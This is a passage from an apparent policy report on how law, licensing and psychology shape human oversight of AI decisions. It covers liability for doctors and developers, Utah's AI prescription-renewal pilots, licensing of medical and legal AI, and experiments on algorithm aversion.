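Employing a doctor does little to protect a hospital from paying damages, because vicarious liability makes the hospital pay for her negligence. She can even increase its costs by overriding a correct AI recommendation, since the patient's lawyer can then show the jury that the hospital's own software was right. A hospital that worries only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to use a doctor who never disagrees with the software, or to use no doctor.

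Hospitals have more to gain from keeping a doctor in the decision if she is an independent contractor, as many American doctors are. A hospital is often not vicariously liable for a contractor's mistakes, so the doctor and her insurer may have to pay instead. An employed doctor can also protect a hospital's reputation, because the hospital can dismiss her after an accident and keep using the software.

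Developers probably benefit most from having a professional between their software and the patient. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that professionals have a duty to "cross-examine" AI advice, much as they should question a human consultant's. A doctor remains responsible for checking the advice if the developer gives her adequate information about the AI's sources, limits and uncertainty. If the software hides its uncertainty or presents speculation as fact, liability moves back to the developer.

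This rule encourages developers to be honest about uncertainty, but it also lets them shift responsibility easily. A developer can add a confidence score and tell the doctor to verify the result, without knowing whether she has time. If the hospital gives her 30 seconds per patient, she can't verify it. A court should then consider what the hospital allowed her to do, as well as what the software displayed.

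Few firms would admit to employing people mainly to take the blame, so it is hard to know how common this is. Doctors do expect to take some of the blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Could developers and insurers take the doctor's place?

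If developers reliably paid for their software's mistakes, patients would have less need for a doctor they could sue. Michael Abràmoff, a physician who founded a company that makes software for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, supports developer liability for some uses. According to *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions*, he thinks the developer should be liable if a provider used the software properly, but the clinician should be if she used it only as an assistant. Under those rules, a hospital that wanted to avoid liability would have a reason to choose autonomous AI.

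The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients to claim compensation from developers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely.

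Under the directive, a doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer of a defective product owes the patient, and a developer can't make defective software safe merely by adding a warning. Both rules make a human reviewer less useful for protecting developers from liability. But developers may still sell their software only to hospitals that promise to have doctors check its output, hoping to prevent injuries or recover some of the compensation from the hospital.

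Software can give a wrong diagnosis without being legally defective, because the test is whether it is as safe as people are entitled to expect. If an AI misses one torn aorta in a thousand and doctors miss ten, a court might decide that the AI is safe enough, leaving the patient it misdiagnosed without compensation. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not a wrongly refused loan or a lost job. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI.

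Insurance could pay for injuries even if doctors didn't review every decision. Suppose an AI causes one serious injury in 10,000 decisions, and the average claim costs $500,000. Expected claims then cost $50 per decision, so a doctor's review that costs $12.50 pays for itself only if it prevents at least a quarter of the injuries. If the AI improves to one injury in 100,000 decisions, expected claims fall to $5 per decision, and the review would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every injury. An insurer might still require a review, but only while it thought the review reduced claims enough to justify its cost.

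Insurers may find AI harder to cover than doctors. Doctors' mistakes are mostly independent of one another, but a faulty software update could injure thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Insurers also need a record of past claims to set a price, and new systems don't have one. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Other insurers are willing to cover AI, and the company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah got malpractice insurance for it.

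A government could go further and compensate patients without asking who was at fault. Holm and colleagues recommend this for medical AI and describe New Zealand's scheme, which began in 1974. Patients there can't sue for damages, but they receive payments for unexpected injuries from treatment, funded by general taxation and levies on earners. Patients no longer need to prove that a doctor was careless or that the software was defective, but the scheme costs more because more people qualify. Hospitals and developers may also take less care if they don't pay for their own mistakes.

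### Accountability without approving each decision

Compensation doesn't satisfy everyone who wants a person to be accountable. An insurer can't go to prison or lose a medical licence, and a victim's family may want an individual to explain what happened. But that individual doesn't need to have approved the decision that caused the harm.

Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have been individually responsible for particular parts of the business. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, regulators can fine or ban her. When software makes lending decisions, the manager responsible for lending doesn't need to approve each loan, but she should be able to show that she tested the software, monitored its results and could stop it.

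Some officials think this kind of responsibility suits AI better than having a human approve every decision. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

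A senior manager is usually better placed to prevent harm than an employee who approves individual outputs, because she can reject a supplier, delay a launch or hire more reviewers. She could still become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little power to prevent, if the software was too complex for her to assess or the board refused to let her switch it off. One manager can also be accountable for millions of automated decisions, so a bank can meet the demand for a responsible person without employing any loan officers.

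## Will licensing bodies let AI practise?

The law reserves prescribing for licensed people, so a hospital couldn't let an AI prescribe even if it agreed to pay for every mistake the AI made. A licence is stricter than a certificate, which people need to use a professional title but not to offer the service. Prescribing without a licence is illegal even if the drug is the right one and the patient knows that the prescriber has no qualifications. Even an AI that is more accurate than a doctor therefore can't practise medicine until someone changes or suspends the rules.

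### Two accounts of licensing

The usual justification for licensing is that patients can't tell a good doctor from a bad one. The state sets a minimum standard so that badly trained doctors can't undercut well-trained ones and take their patients. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, traces American medical licensing to the late nineteenth century, when unevenly trained practitioners competed to sell dubious remedies.

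The other account is that licences protect the incomes of people who already have them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation to keep competitors out. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in 2013 that 29% of American workers needed a licence, and that having one was associated with about 18% higher wages. But licensed workers may be more skilled, so the wage gap alone doesn't show which account is right.

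Nurse practitioners provide a better test, because they have less training than doctors and American states differ in how much they may do without a doctor. Kleiner and other colleagues found in 2016 that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16% but had no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Doctors also earned more where only they could prescribe certain drugs.

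Some licensing boards have protected their own profession from competition. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered unlicensed teeth-whitening businesses to close. Dentists had complained mainly about the businesses' low prices, not about injured customers. In 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it.

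If licences protect patients, good evidence that AI is safe should persuade licensing bodies to let it practise. But if licences protect professionals' incomes, professionals will resist AI more as it improves, because it will be a greater threat to their earnings.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone furthest in testing this. It runs a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator suspends some rules for a supervised trial. In January 2026, it announced a programme that lets an AI take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) calls it the first such programme approved by a state. The AI belongs to Doctronic, a company that also sells video appointments with human doctors.

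For 12 months, Utah's licensing division would not treat prescription renewals by Doctronic's software as unlicensed practice, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an approved list of about 190, which includes asthma inhalers, antidepressants and blood thinners but no controlled substances. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose.

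A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. If they conflict or suggest a problem, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

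At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later, doctors review every renewal afterwards, and finally they review only a sample. Two other Utah pilots follow a similar path:

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Doctor approves beforehand | Doctor reviews all cases afterwards | Doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew common medicines | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
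| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and prescribe topical treatments | First 100 patients | Second stage, covering 500 patients | Weekly sample |

Utah later tightened Doctronic's first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now approve 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to the next stage, so approvals for allergy tablets no longer count towards blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

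A doctor's name stays on every prescription, even after doctors stop approving them individually. The Office says that the named doctor can approve a renewal directly or through a protocol set for the AI. It also says that the licensing standards for these doctors are untouched. But under the Doctronic agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to rely on the AI and be the named prescriber. In the later stages, she would have formal authority over prescriptions that she might never see. She wouldn't even be a rubber stamp, because she would approve nothing. (Patients keep their right to sue.)

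Nolla's pilot, which the state authorised in October 2026, goes further because the AI can start a treatment. The AI analyses photographs of the patient's face and chooses from a fixed set of treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat children, pregnant patients or severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

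The stages in the table come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Office describes stricter stages, in which two independent doctors approve each early prescription. To advance, the AI must match the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing.

Utah has also authorised August AI to renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness to design pelvic floor exercise plans, though neither pilot had begun by early October. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes another project, which tests whether dental hygienists using AI can make some diagnoses without a dentist. In that project, a licensed human still makes the diagnosis, but one with less training than a dentist.

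### What the results show so far

Only Doctronic's pilot has published results. In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor, TechTarget reported. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They therefore disagreed with recommended renewals in about 6.5% of all cases.

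That would be too many disagreements for the Legion pilot, in which the Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with doctors more than 98% of the time in the first stage and more than 99% in the second. But some disagreement is normal among doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another. The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, so the state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

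About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. The worst disagreements carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The Office had no strong evidence that patients benefited, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later stages. In July, doctors were still approving every renewal. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and the state must make a new decision to extend it.

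### The medical board objects

Utah's medical licensing board had no say in the original agreement. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter to the Office, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was in use (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a clinician must check for side effects and new drug interactions, and decide whether the medicine still works, at every refill. They strongly recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion.

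The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They said the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor still approved every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that it had written the letter outside a public meeting.

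The reply answers the board's concern about the first stage but not about the later ones, when the AI would renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. For example, the board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out to the Associated Press that a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The software asks about new illnesses, but a patient may not know about the ulcer or think to mention it.

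But a doctor may not ask. Doctronic claimed in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the board was comparing the AI with an ideal doctor, and the software might be more careful than the doctors it replaced. Neither letter gave evidence of how often doctors' own renewals go wrong, which a fair comparison would require.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes medical AI, told the Associated Press that most opposition came from economic fears. Such fears are a weak explanation for the dispute over refills. Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that doctors aren't paid for renewing prescriptions by email. They would lose more if AI took over first appointments, as Nolla's AI does for acne, so their motives will be harder to judge as the pilots expand.

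The board didn't stop the pilot, but it has gained some influence over later ones. Its working group now reviews proposals with the Office, and officials told the board they had about 40 new proposals to evaluate.

### Medical practice or medical device?

In the United States, the states license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Utah and Doctronic say that renewing a prescription is medical practice, so it is a matter for the state. Bressman argues that Doctronic's software also meets the FDA's definition of a device. Both arguments could be right, in which case Doctronic would need permission from both Utah and the FDA.

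Utah can't waive federal law, and its agreement with Doctronic makes the company responsible for getting any federal permits it needs. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot, but it hasn't tried to stop the pilot. A future administration might be less tolerant.

The FDA's device rules give developers another reason to keep a doctor in the decision. A 2016 federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that acts without a professional doesn't qualify. A company can therefore sometimes avoid FDA review by having a doctor make the final decision, whether or not that improves the decision.

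A second federal problem is that prescription drugs must be prescribed by a practitioner licensed to do so. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The bill would settle the dispute by requiring both permissions. It was still in committee when Bressman wrote in April 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

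### Licensing the AI

A sandbox agreement covers one company for a limited time. Some lawmakers would prefer to license AI permanently. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, would create a new type of health care provider, a company whose AI can offer clinical services under a state licence. The company would need a bond and insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover. A licence would also help it get paid, because health insurers currently have no way to reimburse an AI provider.

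ALEC, a group that writes model laws for conservative state legislators, takes sides in both disputes in its version, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The act treats autonomous AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device" and states that oversight should protect public health, not the economic interests of existing professions. But a state can't remove the FDA's authority by calling software a service.

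Idaho's version, House Bill 945, would have given licensing powers to a new Board of Autonomous Medical Practice instead of the existing medical board. Miller (2026), writing for a free-market group in *House Bill 945*, criticised the bill for creating another government body, with 11 members chosen by the governor. A committee heard the bill on 27 March 2026, but FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026) records no vote in either chamber.

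House lawmakers in Iowa advanced a similar bill, HSB 766, the same week. It would license AI that can diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reported opposition from a group of independent physicians, whose lobbyist said existing boards already update their rules as medicine changes. In July, the Associated Press still described the Iowa and Idaho bills as introduced, not passed.

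A separate licensing board would make it harder for doctors to block a competitor. But if AI companies supplied most of the board's expertise and had the most at stake in its decisions, it might protect those companies instead.

Bressman and his colleagues also favour licensing AI, but with stricter entry requirements. They argue that a system able to interpret tests, adjust doses and counsel patients is more like a clinician than a pacemaker, so it should have to show its competence before it practises and be monitored afterwards. Bressman wants national standards, because companies could otherwise propose their own tests to whichever state was most willing to accept them. No state has adopted this plan, though Utah's officials list physician-style licensing among four possible long-term models. Their version includes a "digital residency," in which the state would monitor a new AI much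 as a hospital supervises a new doctor.

A medical licence suits people partly because one ability is a fair guide to others. Someone who has passed the examinations and worked under supervision for years probably won't invent a laboratory result. Bressman points out that an AI can excel in examinations and still make things up or tell patients what they want to hear. Software can also change overnight, so a licensing body would have to decide whether each updated version was still the AI it had tested. Suspending a bad version could leave thousands of patients without a provider on the same day.

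### Software that gives legal advice

Lawyers have a similar monopoly. American states forbid the unauthorised practice of law, which usually includes advising someone on how the law applies to their own situation. State supreme courts make most of the rules, so lawyers who have become judges decide how much competition other lawyers face.

Legislatures can sometimes overrule licensing bodies. In 1999, a federal judge in Texas held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that produced wills and other documents from a user's answers, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted such software if it carried a clear statement that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

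Utah's supreme court opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020, several years before the state's medical pilots. Approved companies can give legal help through software or people who aren't lawyers. The court classes software that works without a lawyer as high-risk, and companies that use it face closer monitoring. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021. David Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford studied the early results in both states and found no sign of widespread harm to consumers. But lawyers still played a central part in most of the new services, so the study offers only limited evidence about software working alone.

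England reserves far fewer legal tasks for authorised people. Anyone may give legal advice on most subjects, but only authorised people may conduct court cases. In 2025, the regulator for solicitors authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The client must approve each step, the AI may not suggest case law, and named solicitors are responsible for its output.

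Licensing is a much weaker barrier to AI in law than in medicine. A tenant can ask a chatbot how to answer an eviction claim and then represent herself in court, but a patient who gets equally good advice still can't buy antibiotics without a prescription in most countries. American providers of legal advice can also argue that bans on unlicensed legal advice restrict free speech, although a federal appeals court made that argument harder to win in 2025, when it ruled in a case about volunteers advising people with debts. AI can therefore take over much of a lawyer's advisory work without a licence, while prescribing and representing someone in court remain easier to reserve for people.

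### What would persuade a regulator?

In Utah, the AI office can't approve a pilot without the agency that regulates the profession. For medicine, that is usually the licensing division, not the medical board. A permanent change requires legislation or formal rulemaking by the agency. Changing federal limits requires action by the FDA or Congress, and changing most American restrictions on legal practice requires action by a state supreme court. Professional bodies can delay changes and influence their terms, but they often lack the formal authority to stop them.

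Utah relies mostly on evidence that the AI agrees with doctors. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement alone doesn't show that an AI is safe to use independently. The reviews are also too few to rule out rare errors. If doctors review 250 renewals and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 clean reviews, it could still be as high as 0.24%. An error that seriously harmed one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in those reviews. Sampling 5–10% of later cases would also miss most rare errors, so finding them would depend largely on reports from patients or pharmacists.

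Agreement with doctors is also a poor way to recognise an AI that is better than they are. Suppose doctors make the wrong choice in 5% of cases and an AI never does. The AI will agree with them only 95% of the time and fail Legion's 98% test, whereas an AI that copied all their mistakes would pass. A regulator would have to track what happened to patients to find the better system, preferably after randomly assigning some to the AI and others to a doctor. This takes longer than measuring agreement and needs many more patients, especially when serious harm is rare.

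The first exceptions tend to be for routine and fairly low-risk work. Utah's Office says it is less willing to test an AI when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. But routine work isn't always low-risk, as the example of blood thinners shows.

Supporters also argue that AI can help people who can't easily see a doctor. In its proposal, Doctronic says that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. For a patient who would otherwise run out of medicine, an AI could be worth using even if it was somewhat worse than a doctor. But the renewal service is open to patients throughout Utah, including those who already have a good doctor, and the state hasn't yet shown that the people using it lack one.

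Starting with easy cases limits the harm, but it also gives AI formal authority first where its advice can improve least on a doctor's. Microsoft's diagnostic system had its largest lead over general physicians in complex cases. A regulator that required years of agreement with doctors on acne and prescription refills would learn little about whether to trust an AI with complex cases.

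## Do people reject better advice because it comes from a machine?

Even if regulators allow AI advice, doctors, managers or patients may reject good advice because it comes from a machine. People could then go on making decisions long after machines have become better at them. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice or decisions from an algorithm that one would accept from a human. Some experiments have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm.

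### Losing confidence after a mistake

The best-known experiments on aversion to algorithms are older than today's language models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how successful business students had been, using details from their applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how accurate those were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next round would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

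The researchers ran five experiments of this kind with almost 2,400 people, and the model did better than people in all of them. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the task about business students, and nearly twice as large in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. The 741 people who saw both the model's results and a human's were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it win. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so people's pride in their own predictions can't fully explain it.

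People lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, but mostly didn't lose confidence in a human after seeing the human make larger ones. Participants may have expected too much of the model. In the largest experiment, those who had seen no predictions expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. They also overestimated people, expecting 17 correct ranks when people got 2, but seeing the results significantly lowered confidence only in the model.

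### When people prefer the algorithm

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported nearly the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's estimates. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from people.

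The algorithm also had more influence when participants predicted how songs would rank in the charts, or even whether one stranger would find another attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to guess the result of the attraction experiment, the academics expected algorithm aversion.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants could not see the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also willing to use the model, or at least indifferent, before they saw its results.

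People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to machines may therefore be confidence in one's own judgment, which would lead people to discount human advice too. The researchers found this pattern among 70 American national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people. The professionals made less accurate forecasts than ordinary participants who received the same advice from an algorithm.

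Even people who prefer an algorithm may not use it enough. Logg and colleagues told one group that their advice came from a single person, and another that it came from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved about halfway towards the single person's estimate and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% towards the algorithm's, so they gave the algorithm more weight but underused it by more.

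### Which tasks people will leave to AI

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people favour AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personalisation. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations in studies of tasks that met both conditions, and preferred humans by 0.50 in the others.

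The supplement to Qin and colleagues' paper breaks the results down further. With eight outliers removed, they are:

| How the task seems | Preference for AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AI is more capable, and personalisation is unnecessary | +0.27 |
| AI is more capable, but personalisation is necessary | −0.43 |
| AI is less capable, and personalisation is unnecessary | −0.47 |
| AI is less capable, and personalisation is necessary | −0.36 |

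When a task seemed to need personalisation, people preferred humans about as strongly whether or not the AI seemed more capable. Better AI might therefore do little to reduce the demand for humans in fields such as medicine. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* says patients are reluctant to rely on AI to diagnose skin cancer, even though AI can do so at least as well as people. It also points out that a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal while the applicants see it as very personal.

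Independent coders rated each task, so the ratings may not match what the participants believed. The second row of the table includes only 14 samples of participants. The articles date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a language model that could ask about their circumstances and adapt its advice.

Another meta-analysis separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who have to decide whether to follow it. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, bystanders showed no significant preference, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. Someone might rate an AI's health plan as highly as a human's but be less willing to adopt it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt distant, for example, when it had little personal relevance.

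### Doubt or dislike?

Someone who prefers human advice because she doubts an AI's accuracy should change her mind when she sees good evidence. Someone who simply dislikes taking advice from a machine may not. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a model that separates the two. In words, it is

**aversion = w × (expected human quality − expected AI quality) + extra dislike of AI**

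Here *w* is how much a person relies on her beliefs about humans and AI in general, rather than on what she can see of the answer. Suppose she expects an economist's answers to be worth 80 points out of 100 and a chatbot's to be worth 60, and she takes off another 5 because she dislikes chatbots. If she can't judge the answer at all, *w* is 1 and her aversion is 25 points. If she can judge it partly and *w* is one half, her aversion is 15 points. If she can judge it completely, *w* is 0 and her aversion is only the 5 points for dislike.

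Antoniou tested the model on 349 people in Britain, who marked five answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect and earned 50p for each one they marked accurately. He told some participants that the answers came from economists, told others that they came from AI chatbots, and told a third group nothing about the source. The answers were the same in each case. Some participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got questions that required more judgement, where they should have relied more on their beliefs about the source.

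Participants didn't significantly favour the economists on either kind of question. On the judgement questions, they accepted only about 0.13 more of the five answers when economists gave them. The experiment therefore found no evidence of doubt or dislike, but it had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect.

The experiment was also a poor test of whether people dislike taking advice from machines. Someone who does can still admit that a machine got a sum right, especially if she earns 50p for doing so. The participants were bystanders who never had to act on the answers, and the other meta-analysis found no significant preference for humans among bystanders either.

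In the 2015 experiments, most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, which is some evidence that people dislike algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) suggests that people differ. Across various settings, about half preferred a human decision-maker and half an algorithm. Many of those who preferred a human switched when they learned more about the algorithm, probably because they had doubted its accuracy. Many others didn't switch, and they may dislike algorithms or may not have believed what the researchers told them.

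### What people say and what they do

People don't always act on their stated opinions of AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else, from reliance, which means acting on their advice. A doctor with no time to check her software may rely on it without trusting it, while a patient may trust an AI's advice to exercise but not follow it.

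In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a charitable donation decision with real money after talking it over with an AI chatbot, talking it over with another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic. Donations didn't differ between the three groups, so neither kind of adviser had much influence on what people did.

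Surveys also leave out many of the things that affect real choices. People may tell a researcher they would rather have a human, but in practice the human may cost more or have no appointments until next week. At work, an employer may have made the software's answer the default. In Catalonia, people who use a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They confirm or change the tool's assessment rather than making their own first, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether they would freely choose an algorithm.

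### The appeal of being able to change the answer

People are much more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. Those who chose the adjustable model changed its predictions by an average of 4.7 percentiles.

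In a later experiment, tightening the limit on adjustments didn't make people less willing to use the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that adjusting predictions gives people a sense of control and perhaps of owning the final decision. If being allowed to make very small changes is enough, an organisation could satisfy its staff by giving them formal authority over decisions that the software almost entirely determines.

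Some people are also reassured when another person has the final say. Chiara Longoni and colleagues found in 2019 that patients' resistance to medical AI disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

In the maths-test experiment, letting people adjust the model made them more accurate, because many would otherwise have relied on their own worse predictions. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used a similar task, but the alternative to the model was another person's predictions instead of the participant's own. The 292 participants were mostly students in Zurich. The researchers selected human predictions that were almost identical to the model's, and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate on average.

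Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its prediction unchanged, and 73% of the time when they could adjust it. They also felt more confident in the result when they could adjust it, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They adjusted predictions with large errors less often than those with small errors, and by smaller amounts.

The same freedom to adjust can help in one experiment and hurt in the other. If people's own predictions in the first experiment were off by 22.5 percentiles and the model's by 17.5, each person who switched to the model gained 5 percentiles of accuracy. The freedom to adjust raised use of the model by 44 percentage points, so adjustments could add as much as 2.9 percentiles of error to the model's predictions before that freedom made people less accurate on average. In the second experiment, people who switched gave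 up human advice that was just as good, so they gained nothing to offset the harm from adjustments.

Letting people adjust a better algorithm's output is therefore most valuable when they would otherwise refuse to use it. If nearly everyone at a hospital already used its diagnostic software, letting them change the output would persuade few new users, but bad changes would still make diagnoses worse.

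### Does aversion fade with experience?

Evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI makes people more willing to accept it. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects covering more than 119,000 people and found a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI. The decrease might be because people are getting used to AI, but AI has also improved, and researchers may have begun to study different tasks.

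Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. *The confidence equation*, a *Journal of Management Studies* summary, describes six such studies, in which people rated companies' credit with help from AI. Over three sessions, their initial estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions and their accuracy improved. But they usually kept giving extra weight to their own first impressions.

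*Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI* describes a study in which more than 1,000 Americans answered questions six times over ten months. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI, especially personally meaningful ones, while their use of it for professional writing stayed fairly stable. Qin and colleagues also found stronger aversion in countries where more people used the internet, which is hard to explain if aversion comes mainly from unfamiliarity with technology.

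The effect of experience probably depends on how often people see the AI fail. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, 401 people made financial predictions for 18 days. They tended to use inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human. A better AI would give people fewer reasons to lose confidence. Someone who sees 50 outputs from a system that is wrong 10% of the time has a 99% chance of seeing at least one error. The chance falls to about 40% if the system is wrong 1% of the time, and to about 5% if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

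Language models complicate this because users may not notice the models' errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that a conversation can reveal more about an adviser's competence than a number alone, but also gives the adviser more ways to persuade. It says it is unknown how people adjust their trust over repeated natural conversations. Experience could even make people trust AI too much. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments since 2020 and concludes that people may underuse helpful AI but also rely too much on flawed systems.

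### How far this applies to high-stakes decisions

Most participants in the main experiments were students or online workers who stood to gain or lose a few dollars. Higher stakes would give people a stronger reason to choose the more accurate adviser. But high-stakes decisions tend to feel personal, and both meta-analyses suggest that people are more likely to prefer a human adviser when a decision feels personal.

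People also find it harder to learn which adviser is better when the stakes are high. In the 2015 experiments, participants who saw the model's results learned the right answer straight after each prediction. A judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and a doctor may not learn for years whether another treatment would have worked better. In Antoniou's model, *w* stays high in such cases, so unfounded doubt about AI could last a long time.

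The studies of radiologists and judges are more direct evidence about high-stakes work. The radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and the judges overrode an algorithm in the wrong cases. But neither study tested whether they would have treated the same advice differently if it had come from a colleague. They may have been overconfident in their own judgement, like the national security professionals, rather than averse to machines.

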